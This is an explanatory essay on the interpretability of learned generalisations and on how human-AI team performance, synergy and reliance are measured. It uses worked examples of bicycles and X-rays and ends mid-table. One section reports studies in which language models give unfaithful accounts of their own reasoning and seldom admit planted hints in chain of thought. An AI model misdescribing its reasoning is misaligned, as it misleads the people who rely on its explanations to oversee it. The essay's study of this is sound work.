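# Interpretability of learned generalisations for human-AI teaming

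## What is a learned generalisation, and what can a person see of it?

In machine learning, a computer works out from examples how to treat cases it has not met. Hospital software learns from old X-rays and then classifies new ones. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous body of text and then answers questions that nobody has phrased in quite that way before. A learned generalisation is what the system extracts from the examples and applies to new cases. It can be a list of rules, a store of remembered cases, or the numerical weights of a neural network, which can run to billions.

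People seldom leave an important decision entirely to software. A radiologist, for example, looks at the software's classification and then signs the report herself. Researchers call such a pair a human-AI team, meaning a person and an AI system that jointly produce one decision or piece of work. Interpretability is the effort to make the system's part in it understandable. Much of that effort rests on the hope that the two should work better together if the person can see what the system has learned and how it will treat the next case, that is, if the generalisation has high inspectability. Experiments can test this claim, which is about people as well as software.

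### Three senses of one word

The word "generalisation" can mean the process of constructing general concepts and rules from examples, the product of that process (the concepts and rules themselves), or the application of that product to new data. *Generalization by People and Machines* distinguishes these three meanings. It is a report by Hammer, Ilievski and colleagues on a May 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings.

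*Aligning generalization between humans and machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), the paper that grew out of the seminar, describes the scheme in more detail. The process may abstract a schema from particular instances, extend an existing schema to further situations, or adapt one to a new context by analogy. The product may be a definition, a typical example, a set of stored examples, a probability distribution or a mathematical function. Most of the mathematical theory concerns the application, in particular how often a model will err on new data, and it usually assumes that the new data come from the same source as the training data. Ilievski and colleagues point out that no guarantees exist in the general case for data from a different source ("out-of-distribution" data).

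A learned generalisation is the product of learning, and a person might want to inspect it. An engineer who reports that a model "generalises well" is describing the application of that product to new cases. She can establish this with a set of test cases without understanding the product itself.

### Twelve bicycles, learned three ways

An invented example shows how much depends on the form a learned generalisation takes. A rental shop records the age of twelve bicycles in years and their distance since the last service in hundreds of kilometres, so (4, 7) means four years old and 700 km. Six bicycles got through the following month: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2), (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 2). Six broke down: (4, 7), (5, 7), (5, 8), (6, 7), (6, 9) and (7, 6). The shop wants a forecast for a thirteenth bicycle, which is ten years old and has covered only 200 km since its last service. No bicycle in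 the records is similar, because all those older than four years had covered at least 600 km since their last service.

A rule learner searches for a short condition that sorts the twelve bicycles correctly. Age alone fails, since one four-year-old bicycle broke down and another did not. Distance alone works, so the learner outputs a single rule, which predicts a breakdown if a bicycle has gone more than 500 km since its last service and no breakdown otherwise. Anyone can see that the rule ignores age and can work out without a computer that it predicts no breakdown for the thirteenth bicycle. Anyone can also object to the rule, and a mechanic who has seen ten-year-old brake cables would probably say that age matters.

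A nearest-neighbour method keeps the twelve records without summarising them. For a new bicycle, it measures the straight-line distance from the new pair of numbers to every stored pair, picks the three closest and takes a vote. For (10, 2) these are (7, 6) at distance 5.0, which broke down, (4, 2) at 6.0, which did not, and (6, 7) at 6.4, which did. The forecast is a breakdown, by two votes to one. The method gives a person no general statement to read, but they can judge whether the three comparisons are apt. Here they are not very apt, because the nearest match is 5.0 away, while each of the twelve stored bicycles has a neighbour within 1.5. The choice of units also affects the forecast, which is easy to miss. If the records give distance in single kilometres, differences in kilometres far outweigh differences in years, the three nearest bicycles are all ones that did not break down, and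 the forecast changes to no breakdown.

The third learner is a small neural network with two intermediate units. Write *a* for age and *d* for distance in hundreds of kilometres, and suppose that training settles on these values:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.5*a* + 0.6*d* − 3)
- unit 2 = max(0, 2 − 0.3*a* − 0.3*d*)
- score = 2 × unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 − 3

A positive score means a predicted breakdown, and the standard formula 1/(1 + e^−score) turns the score into a probability. The network sorts all twelve bicycles correctly. For the thirteenth, which is unlike any in the records, unit 1 is 3.2, unit 2 is 0 and the score is 3.4, so the network still gives a breakdown probability of 97%.

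A person can see all nine numbers, but none of them has an obvious meaning. A little algebra shows that the network forecasts a breakdown exactly when *a* + 1.2*d* is more than 9, because unit 2 is zero wherever the score is near the borderline. The network in effect adds age and distance into a single measure of wear. Nobody can do this algebra by hand for a network with billions of weights.

The three learners agree on twelve bicycles but disagree on the thirteenth, and the records are not enough to determine which forecast is right. A reader of the products can see the assumption behind each forecast, for instance that age doesn't matter, or that a year of age counts for nearly as much as 100 km of riding.

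### Three families of method

The bicycle learners stand for the three families into which Ilievski and colleagues sort the field. Statistical methods, deep learning among them, infer a model of a whole population from observations, typically by minimising error on the training data. Knowledge-informed methods start from an explicit theory or a language of rules and look for evidence that confirms or adjusts it. Instance-based methods carry over what they know about individual past cases to an individual new one. The paper scores the families on ten properties, deliberately without partial credit:

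| Property | Statistical | Knowledge-informed | Instance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct inference on familiar kinds of data | yes | no | no |
| Can approximate almost any pattern | yes | no | yes |
| Efficient on large data | yes | no | yes |
| Learns from a few samples | no | yes | yes |
| Robust to noise, shifts and out-of-distribution data | no | no | yes |
| Composes known parts in new ways | no | yes | no |
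| Handles complex data | yes | no | no |
| Memorises training samples reliably | no | no | yes |
| Manipulates knowledge explicitly | no | yes | no |
| Explainable predictions | no | yes | no |

The table is tidier than the field. Take CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses as a main exhibit. CORELS searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

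(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The first term is ordinary statistical learning, but the resulting list is a symbolic representation, which holds knowledge in discrete units with fixed meanings. From data on Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. On that data, Rudin reports accuracy similar to that of COMPAS, a proprietary score widely used in US courts that draws on more than 130 factors. A method's family is therefore a poor guide to how readable its output will be.

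### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

The CORELS list is interpretable by design because a person can read the rules the model uses. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a second method or the model itself produces afterwards to account for an output. Examples are heat maps over an image and a paragraph in which a chatbot justifies its answer.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warned against treating "readable" as one property. A model is simulatable, in his strict version, if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it. A model can have one of these properties without the others. The bicycle network is simulatable with a pocket calculator but barely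 decomposable, while a rule list with four thousand entries is decomposable but too long to step through. Lipton therefore denied that rules, trees or linear models are readable by nature. Researchers now allow for this in practice. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of readable models, caps the depth of its decision trees so that a person can still follow them.

Rudin argues against post-hoc explanation of high-stakes models because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong somewhere the user cannot identify. An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how it produces them. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the American data, so a simple stand-in that predicts arrest from race might make similar predictions to a model that never uses race. Similarly, in the bicycle example,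 the rule "more than 500 km means a breakdown" reproduces the network's forecasts for all twelve recorded bicycles but omits age, which determines the forecast for the thirteenth.

She also calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. That seems right for arrest records and bicycles. It helps little with language models, because nobody has a short rule list that can do what they do, and most of the methods available for explaining them are post-hoc.

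Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model, as the inequality *a* + 1.2*d* > 9 does for the bicycle network's forecasts. A local explanation covers a single output. For one bicycle, age contributed 10 and distance 2.4, so age alone was enough to exceed the threshold of 9. Local explanations are easier to produce, but it is also easier to read too much into them. A common kind is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a classification. Lipton notes that changing one pixel can yield a very different map. Rudin shows maps for one photograph of a dog that look nearly the same whether the label being explained is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

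### Plausible and faithful

Suppose the shop's software attached the note "this bicycle has probably rusted while standing idle" to its forecast. A mechanic would find the note convincing, but nothing in the network has anything to do with rust. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and they argue that confusing the two is dangerous. A judge may be worst off if they mistake a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a risk score for a faithful one.

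Jacovi and Goldberg make two points that bear on any experiment with teams. People cannot confirm that an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Better team performance does not confirm it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, which would still be false as an account of the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also disagree with Rudin, because they hold models with "inherent" interpretability to the same tests as other models. Much of this disagreement goes away once the kind of model is specified. With a three-rule list, the text a person reads is the procedure the computer runs. Jacovi and Goldberg's own example is attention weights, numbers inside a language network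 that researchers had taken as a readable record of which inputs influenced its output, until later work cast doubt on that. Faithfulness comes in degrees, and they consider a perfectly faithful explanation of a complex model a "unicorn".

Language models make the problem acute because they explain themselves fluently. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one. "Chain of thought", the written reasoning that many models produce before answering, can also misdescribe how a model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks that the steps matter to the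 answer, that the answer depend on the steps, that no critical cause be missing and, more loosely, that the reasoning be sound. Models often fall short of these conditions. In one experiment the paper reviews, researchers planted an answer in the question, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate the problem. Of the 1,000 papers they examined, 217 relied on chain of thought to show how the model actually works.

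When nobody knows the true mechanism, one way to grade an explanation is to test whether it helps predict what the model would do if the input changed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. They suspected the parameter names, "max" and "min". With neutral names, the error appeared once in 30 attempts. They then gave an AI predictor three tools that read a network's internal activity, and none of the tools improved its forecasts of such changes over reading the conversation alone. The predictor was a language model, not a person, but the result suggests that researchers can extract a lot of information from a network without getting better at predicting its behaviour.

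### Why a team might need a bridge

Ilievski and colleagues use these distinctions in an argument about human-AI teams. People generalise from a few examples, using common sense and causal models, and form sparse concepts that they can recombine and apply in new fields. Statistical systems learn correlations from large amounts of data and form probability distributions. These different processes produce different generalisations, which apply differently to new cases. When a person and a machine agree, matching outputs are enough. When they disagree, for example when the software classifies a tumour as type 1 and the doctor classifies it as type 3, they need a way to compare reasons. Ilievski and colleagues suggest that explanations based on shared concepts and relations could provide one.

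The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2025) rejects the contrast, holding that people and neural networks learn in more or less the same way. He also complains that much of the paper's critique concerns older machine learning. When the paper turns to recent generative systems, he writes, its argument shifts from "it can't" to "we don't know how it does it".

Recent results support him on raw ability. The ARC-AGI tests present puzzles a system has not seen before, so they are a fair check on the claim that statistical systems cope badly with unfamiliar data. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score in the competition on the second edition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The third edition places a system in interactive games with no stated rules or goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% for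 that model with the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model plays. The news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model reached 99.9% with a different connection to the games. OpenAI had already tripled an earlier model's score by letting it retain its previous reasoning and condense long histories, as it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Some of the apparent failure to generalise was therefore due to lost information about earlier steps. Results on puzzle games may not carry over to tumours, but a flat "no" for statistical systems on unfamiliar data is out of date.

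The evidence on composition, the recombining of known parts, is more mixed. Anthropic traced how Claude answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that it first activated "Texas" and then "Austin". When the researchers swapped in "California", the output became "Sacramento", which is good evidence of real combination. But *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) still cites findings that leading language models fail at composition. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on some pairings of four shapes and eight colours and tested them on others. Showing more of the pairings helped more than showing more pictures of the same ones. It therefore seems more accurate to say that composition depends on what training covered, which users usually don't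 know, than to call it weak. Ilievski and colleagues acknowledged progress on composition but doubted that it was predictable, and later evidence supports that doubt better than it supports their table.

The case for a bridge still holds, because it requires machines to generalise differently from people, not worse. There is decent evidence that they do. Google DeepMind (2025) observes that a vision system able to identify hundreds of car models may miss what a car and an airplane have in common. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a language model that adds by manipulating numbers arranged in circles. People may be no better at reporting their own workings. Lipton suspected that humans, too, decide and explain through separate processes, which supports Downes. But Downes offers "we don't know how it does it" as a weaker claim to fall back on, and that is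 exactly the problem for a doctor who disagrees with a tumour classification.

The next step in the argument is weaker, because two partners who generalise differently do not necessarily need explanations. A doctor might learn from experience which scans the software gets wrong and do very well without reading any explanations. The paper offers a perspective on this point but no experiment.

### Five uses of inspection

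People inspect a generalisation for different reasons, and a form that suits one may be useless for another. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several reasons from research on human explanation: improving one's own understanding for future decisions, checking the explainer's understanding, teaching the explainer, assigning blame, and persuading. For someone working with an AI system, five uses matter most.

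The bicycle mechanic may want to predict the software's forecast for a bicycle it hasn't seen, which the 500 km rule makes trivial. He may want to check a particular forecast and catch it when it is wrong, and the three remote neighbours help with that. He has to decide how far to trust the system, and a readable rule could mislead him as easily as help him if he mistakes its neatness for accuracy. He may want to correct the system, but someone must first decide whether he or the model is mistaken. Adding "or is more than eight years old" to the rule takes a moment, and the rule still gets all twelve recorded cases right, whereas changing any one of the network's weights can also shift its scores for other bicycles. Finally, he may want to learn from the system. Perhaps he had always judged by age and never noticed how much the distance since a service matters. Researchers call machine learning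 "ultra-strong" when people who see its output perform better than they would by studying the examples alone.

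## How is the performance of a human-AI team measured?

Testing whether inspection helps a human-AI team requires scoring the team's performance. The standard design has three conditions: people judge a set of cases alone, the AI judges the same cases alone, and people judge them after seeing the AI's output. The researchers know the right answer to every case, so they can score all three.

A human-AI team achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy, which many papers call complementarity, if it also does better than the AI alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same distinction and cites a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in which teams on average achieved augmentation but not synergy. Augmentation is much easier to achieve than synergy. Someone who is right on 70% of cases can reach 80% by copying an AI that is right on 80%, which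 would look like a success for the team in an experiment that didn't test the AI alone.

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, express synergy as a formula. They give every decision a loss, which measures its distance from the truth. For a yes-or-no question the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and for a price estimate it can be the size of the error. The average loss over N cases is

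L = (l₁ + l₂ + … + l_N) / N

for the human (L_H), the AI (L_AI) and the team (L_team). The team reaches "complementary team performance" when

L_team < min(L_H, L_AI).

A team that only equals its better member does not qualify.

### One hundred X-rays

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each check the same 100 X-rays for fractures. Working alone, the radiologist gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. She then sees the AI's answers and may change her own.

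| Who is right alone | X-rays | What the radiologist does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | keeps the shared answer | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | follows the AI on 14 | 14 |
| Only the radiologist | 10 | holds firm on 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | keeps the shared answer | 0 |

The team gets 78 right, so it achieves augmentation but not synergy. In the formula, the losses are 0.30 for the radiologist, 0.20 for the AI and 0.22 for the team. If she kept her own reading on seven of the ten X-rays that only she had read correctly, the team would get 81 right and achieve synergy.

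The team's score can differ from the AI's only where she overrules it. In the first version she does so ten times, rightly on four X-rays and wrongly on six, so the team finishes two below the AI. In the second version she is right seven times and wrong six times, and the team finishes one above. Her 14 good decisions to follow the AI raise her above her own 70 but can't raise the team above 80. (A real experiment would need many more cases, since seven right overrides against six wrong ones is about what coin tosses would produce.)

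Hemmer and colleagues also calculate the most a team could gain, which is the number of errors that the better member makes alone, or 20 here. The radiologist had the right answer for ten of those X-rays. On the other ten, the pair would have to reach an answer that neither had given. Hemmer and colleagues give the example of a doctor who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer. By pooling what they know, the two might recognise a benign tumour. In another of their examples, the AI alone makes 13 errors in 25 decisions, the person alone makes 15, and the team makes 9. The team therefore achieves 4 of a possible 13 improvements, or 31%.

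This potential exists when the members have different information or different abilities. Hemmer and colleagues tested the effect of information by having people estimate house prices with a photograph that the AI did not have. They tested the effect of ability with image classification. Both experiments produced synergy. If a person and an AI make nearly all the same mistakes, even a good explanation may show no benefit because there is little for it to improve.

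### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

The team's score does not reveal which of the radiologist's decisions cost it points. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a measure that does. They record the person's first answer, then show the AI's advice, then record the final answer, a procedure they take from research on human advisers. Without the first answer, an experimenter cannot tell whether someone followed good advice or held the same opinion anyway. For the same reason they leave out the cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, which here leaves 30 X-rays. They then calculate two ratios:

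- relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right = 14/20 = 70%
- relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where only the person was right = 4/10 = 40%

Appropriate reliance means doing well on both. In this example the team's score is 60 + 20 × (relative AI reliance) + 10 × (relative self-reliance). If relative AI reliance is 70%, synergy requires relative self-reliance above 60%. If she followed only half of the good advice, the team would only match the AI even if she rejected all the bad advice.

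A single overall rate can be misleading. The radiologist resolves 18 of the 30 disagreements correctly, or 60%, but she would have resolved 20 correctly by following the AI every time, without exercising any judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Averaging the two ratios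 could have hidden both effects.

Researchers use different terms for the same behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, notes that when a radiologist abandons a wrong answer for correct AI advice, some researchers call it "correct AI reliance" and others "beneficial over-reliance". The review also finds little research on whether the measures are valid across different fields.

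Schemmer and colleagues add that overruling an AI that is better on average makes sense only if its errors follow a pattern that a person can recognise. If the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the AI. An explanation can therefore help someone overrule the AI only if it exposes such a pattern or reveals something about the particular case.

### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong places

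Many tasks call for an estimate, and there researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an estate agent values a flat at €200,000, sees an AI estimate of €300,000 and settles on €240,000, she has moved 40% of the way towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice and 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate. It also doesn't depend on the true price, so a weight of 0.4 could be too low (if the flat is worth €300,000) or too high (if it is worth €200,000).

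Even when researchers know the right answers, a poor result can have two causes. The person may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or may follow it about as often as she should but on the wrong cases. Researchers can use statistical decision theory to separate these causes by comparing the person with two hypothetical decision-makers. The first has the same information as the person and makes the best possible use of it. The second must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did but may choose the cases.

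Suppose that 12 of the 30 disputed X-rays are blurred, and that the AI is right on 4 of these and the radiologist on 8. On the 18 sharp X-rays, the AI is right on 16 and the radiologist on 2. If blur is the only useful clue, the ideal decision-maker keeps the radiologist's answer on the blurred X-rays and follows the AI on all 18 sharp ones, for a team score of 60 + 8 + 16 = 84.

The radiologist in the first version followed the AI on 20 X-rays, rightly on 14 and wrongly on 6. If she had to follow it 20 times, her best choice would be the 18 sharp X-rays and any two blurred ones, which would give her an average score of 83.3. Following the AI slightly too often therefore lowers her score by 0.7 points. The rest of her loss, from 83.3 to her actual 78, comes from following the AI on the wrong X-rays. Telling her to trust the AI less would help very little, but she could gain several points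 by learning that it struggles with blurred images.

### When can a team win at all?

The count of right and wrong overrides works well beyond this example. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version for yes-or-no decisions, without assuming anything about how the person or the AI reaches an answer. If the team never departs from an answer on which both members agree, it achieves synergy exactly when two conditions hold:

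- among disagreements that end with the person's answer, the person is right more often than the AI
- among disagreements that end with the AI's answer, the AI is right more often than the person

If the AI is the better member, the condition on the person's answers is enough, because the other then holds automatically.

The theorem also distinguishes synergy from appropriate reliance. A radiologist who follows right advice on 12 of 20 X-rays and resists wrong advice on 6 of 10 responds correctly to most disagreements of each kind. Her team still gets only 78 right, because she overrules the AI eight times when it is right and only six times when it is wrong.

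Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical decisions. In each, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns below show the two reliance ratios, calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
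| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

All seven teams achieved augmentation, but only the three for spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions achieved synergy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

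Judging by the counts, the four failures look more like underreliance. Doctors resisted at least 85% of the wrong advice that contradicted a right first answer, but they lost ground by rejecting most of the right advice. On knee MRIs, they kept their own answer against the AI 440 times and were right 202 times. Asking for a first answer makes reliance measurable, but it may also reduce it, since people may be reluctant to give up an answer they have just committed to. Campagner and colleagues recommend the practice as a way to make people less deferential. Five of the seven studies also used a simulated AI, and the largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from the smallest set, with 288 decisions.

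Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, find that whether any method of combining two members' answers can produce synergy depends on their error correlation, which is high when both tend to fail on the same cases. The radiologist and the AI share ten errors, compared with about six if their errors were independent, which gives an error correlation of about 0.22. Guo and colleagues prove that when the correlation is above a certain threshold, no rule that uses only the two answers and the members' stated confidence can beat the better member. Their model assumes that each member's evidence follows a bell curve and that confidence roughly tracks accuracy. They tested it on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which is indistinguishable from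 zero.

The general idea is sound, but the paper's simple formula for the threshold works only for members who are barely better than chance. For two members who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The paper's verbal summary puts the threshold at 0.8 in that case and says near-perfect members need a correlation near zero, which conflicts with a threshold that rises with accuracy. A hospital shouldn't use the formula to decide whether to buy an AI system.

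The proof also does not cover discussions that produce new answers, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. A doctor who can read the AI's reasons has more information than just an answer and a confidence level, so the proof does not limit what inspection might achieve.

Synergy also depends on how the members' error rates differ between kinds of case. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a 2022 model by Donahue and colleagues, which assumes that the team's error rate on each kind of case lies somewhere between those of its members. Such a team cannot achieve synergy if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if the members' error rates are the same for every kind. The radiologist can contribute because, among disputed images, she does better than the AI on blurred ones and worse on sharp ones.

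In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) sets a stricter standard by comparing the team with the better of the two answers on every case. The better answer is correct on 90 of the 100 X-rays. A radiologist who only chooses between her own answer and the AI's can get at most 90 right, so no such team achieves complementarity by this standard. Averaging probabilities doesn't help, because if one member gives the true diagnosis a probability of 60% and the other 80%, any average falls below 80%. Averaging numerical estimates can beat both members. For example, if a flat is worth €250,000, valuations of €200,000 and €300,000 average to exactly the right answer.

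Ferrario suggests that researchers should rethink their experiments if this standard is appropriate for high-stakes decisions. The standard seems better suited to marking the upper limit of performance, since only someone who always knew which member to believe would score 90. A hospital would reasonably welcome 85.

### What synergy is evidence of

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object to treating synergy as the gold standard. They argue that it lacks a proper theory. Hemmer and colleagues trace synergy to differences in information and ability but do not explain how separate judgements, whether from people or machines, are combined into one. A newer framework, which Carnegie Mellon University presents as a guide to dividing reasoning, memory and attention between people and AI, is in their view neither formal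 nor prescriptive. They also point out that synergy can be calculated only once the right answers are known, so it cannot help a doctor decide whom to believe about a current patient. Because synergy is purely relative, two very poor decision-makers can achieve it by performing slightly better together than either does alone. They add that it ignores the size of the gain and the effort needed to achieve it.

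Their remedy draws on reliabilism, the theory in epistemology that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. They treat the person, the AI and their way of working together as a single belief-producing process. A record of synergy is then evidence that the process is reliable, which gives a patient or a regulator some reason to accept its results. A team can also be reliable without synergy, since a doctor who always defers to a perfect AI is perfectly reliable but cannot outperform it. Synergy alone is not sufficient evidence of reliability, so they also want to know whether the team performs steadily over time and after software updates, whether it predicts the right thing, and who monitors it.

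The objection about timing is weaker than it sounds. Every accuracy figure comes from past cases, as Ferrario and colleagues concede, but a hospital can still use it to choose between ways of working. Their proposal doesn't change how to calculate synergy, but it does correct the common inference that people should accept a team's decisions because the team outperformed both of its members in an experiment.

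### Trust questionnaires

Many studies ask people how much they trust the system. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone or something, whereas reliance means acting on advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws this distinction and cites earlier findings that people may accept AI advice despite reservations about the system. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides the advice is still the best option available.

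*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured both how much people said they relied on an AI system and how they behaved when using it. People who reported relying on the system more followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed them. Self-reported reliance had a weaker correlation, 0.26, with how often people used the AI's explanations. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less.

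Even a perfect correlation between reported trust and how often people follow the AI's advice would not show that they follow it only when it is right. The radiologist could report high trust and accept the AI's wrong reading in all ten cases where her own had been right. Questionnaires are useful for other purposes, such as finding out whether people would choose to use the system again, but they are a poor substitute for recorded decisions as evidence that a readable model makes a better team.

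### Time, workload, fairness and skill

The version of the team that gets 81 X-rays right beats the AI by one. If each X-ray takes the radiologist three minutes, she spends five hours to gain that one correct reading. Ferrario and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report "efficient" complementarity, which weighs the gain against the time and mental effort needed to achieve it. Researchers can record time directly, but they usually measure effort with questionnaires about mental demand and frustration. Explanations need particular attention because reading them takes time and effort.

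An overall gain can also hide a loss for some patients. Suppose half of the X-rays come from patients over 65. The AI alone reads 42 of those correctly and 38 of the others, while the team reads 40 and 41 correctly. The team has achieved synergy, with 81 correct readings against the AI's 80, but the older patients would have been better off with the AI alone. This loss is visible only if each group is scored separately.

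Skill changes more slowly. A radiologist who relies on the AI for a year may get worse at reading X-rays without it, a risk that Campagner and colleagues call skill atrophy. To detect it, researchers would have to repeat the person-alone condition after a period of use. Otherwise, the decline could look like progress. If her unaided score falls from 70 to 65 while the team's stays at 78, the augmentation grows from 8 points to 13, although the team has not improved and she would do worse if the software failed. Her unaided skill could also improve if the AI teaches her something, and studies of learning from explanations use the same kind of unaided test to check for this.

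### New kinds of case

All of these scores describe the cases that researchers happened to use. Ilievski and colleagues want evaluations to cover task results, people's experience of the collaboration and its long-term consequences, but they find "little research on evaluating the generalisation of such teams".

A team can fail on new cases in ways that can't be predicted from either member's scores on old cases. Suppose the radiologist has learned to overrule the AI on blurred images and follow it on sharp ones. Her hospital then buys a better scanner, which makes nearly all the images sharp, but the AI wasn't trained on images from it and misreads many of them. Her habit used to improve the team's score, but now it leads her to accept the AI's mistakes, and the team could do worse than she would alone.

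To test for this, researchers would run all three conditions twice with the same people, once on familiar cases and once on cases of a new kind. They could also show one group of participants only the AI's past results and let another group inspect what it had learned. Past results show only how well the AI did on the old scanner's images. Participants who saw that it had learned to recognise fractures by a texture peculiar to that scanner would have a reason to distrust it before its first mistake.

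## Do human-AI teams do better than their better member, and do explanations help?

Experiments on human-AI teams, like the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, have mixed results on whether teams achieve synergy. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect and to find out what the more successful ones have in common. In two large meta-analyses by the same three researchers, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the team did worse than its better member.

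### Two meta-analyses

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, searched three databases for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. They found 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the team. Most of the AI systems classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images.

Scores on different tasks are not comparable, so the researchers converted each comparison into Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. Suppose radiologists working alone read 70 of 100 X-rays correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10. With a g of 0.64, radiologists working with AI would average about 76. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

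Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI and left nearly all the work to AI agents. The agents started from 1,759 records and followed citations in both directions from every paper that qualified, which yielded 15,495 records. One agent screened titles and abstracts and passed 2,403 papers. Another read those in full, accepted 420 and extracted 1,955 effect sizes. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed and report scores for people alone and for the team, but it did not need a score for the AI alone.

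The researchers reviewed 30 papers at each stage themselves as a "sanity check". The pipeline ran on OpenAI models, so they also had an Anthropic model re-examine 30 random papers per stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. This agreement is limited evidence that the decisions were right, because the pipeline rejected 84% of papers at screening and 83% at the full-paper stage, so an auditor that rejected everything would have agreed almost as often. The check on the extracted numbers is better evidence. The Anthropic model found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size, although finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in about one paper in ten.

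| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | mostly non-generative | generative |
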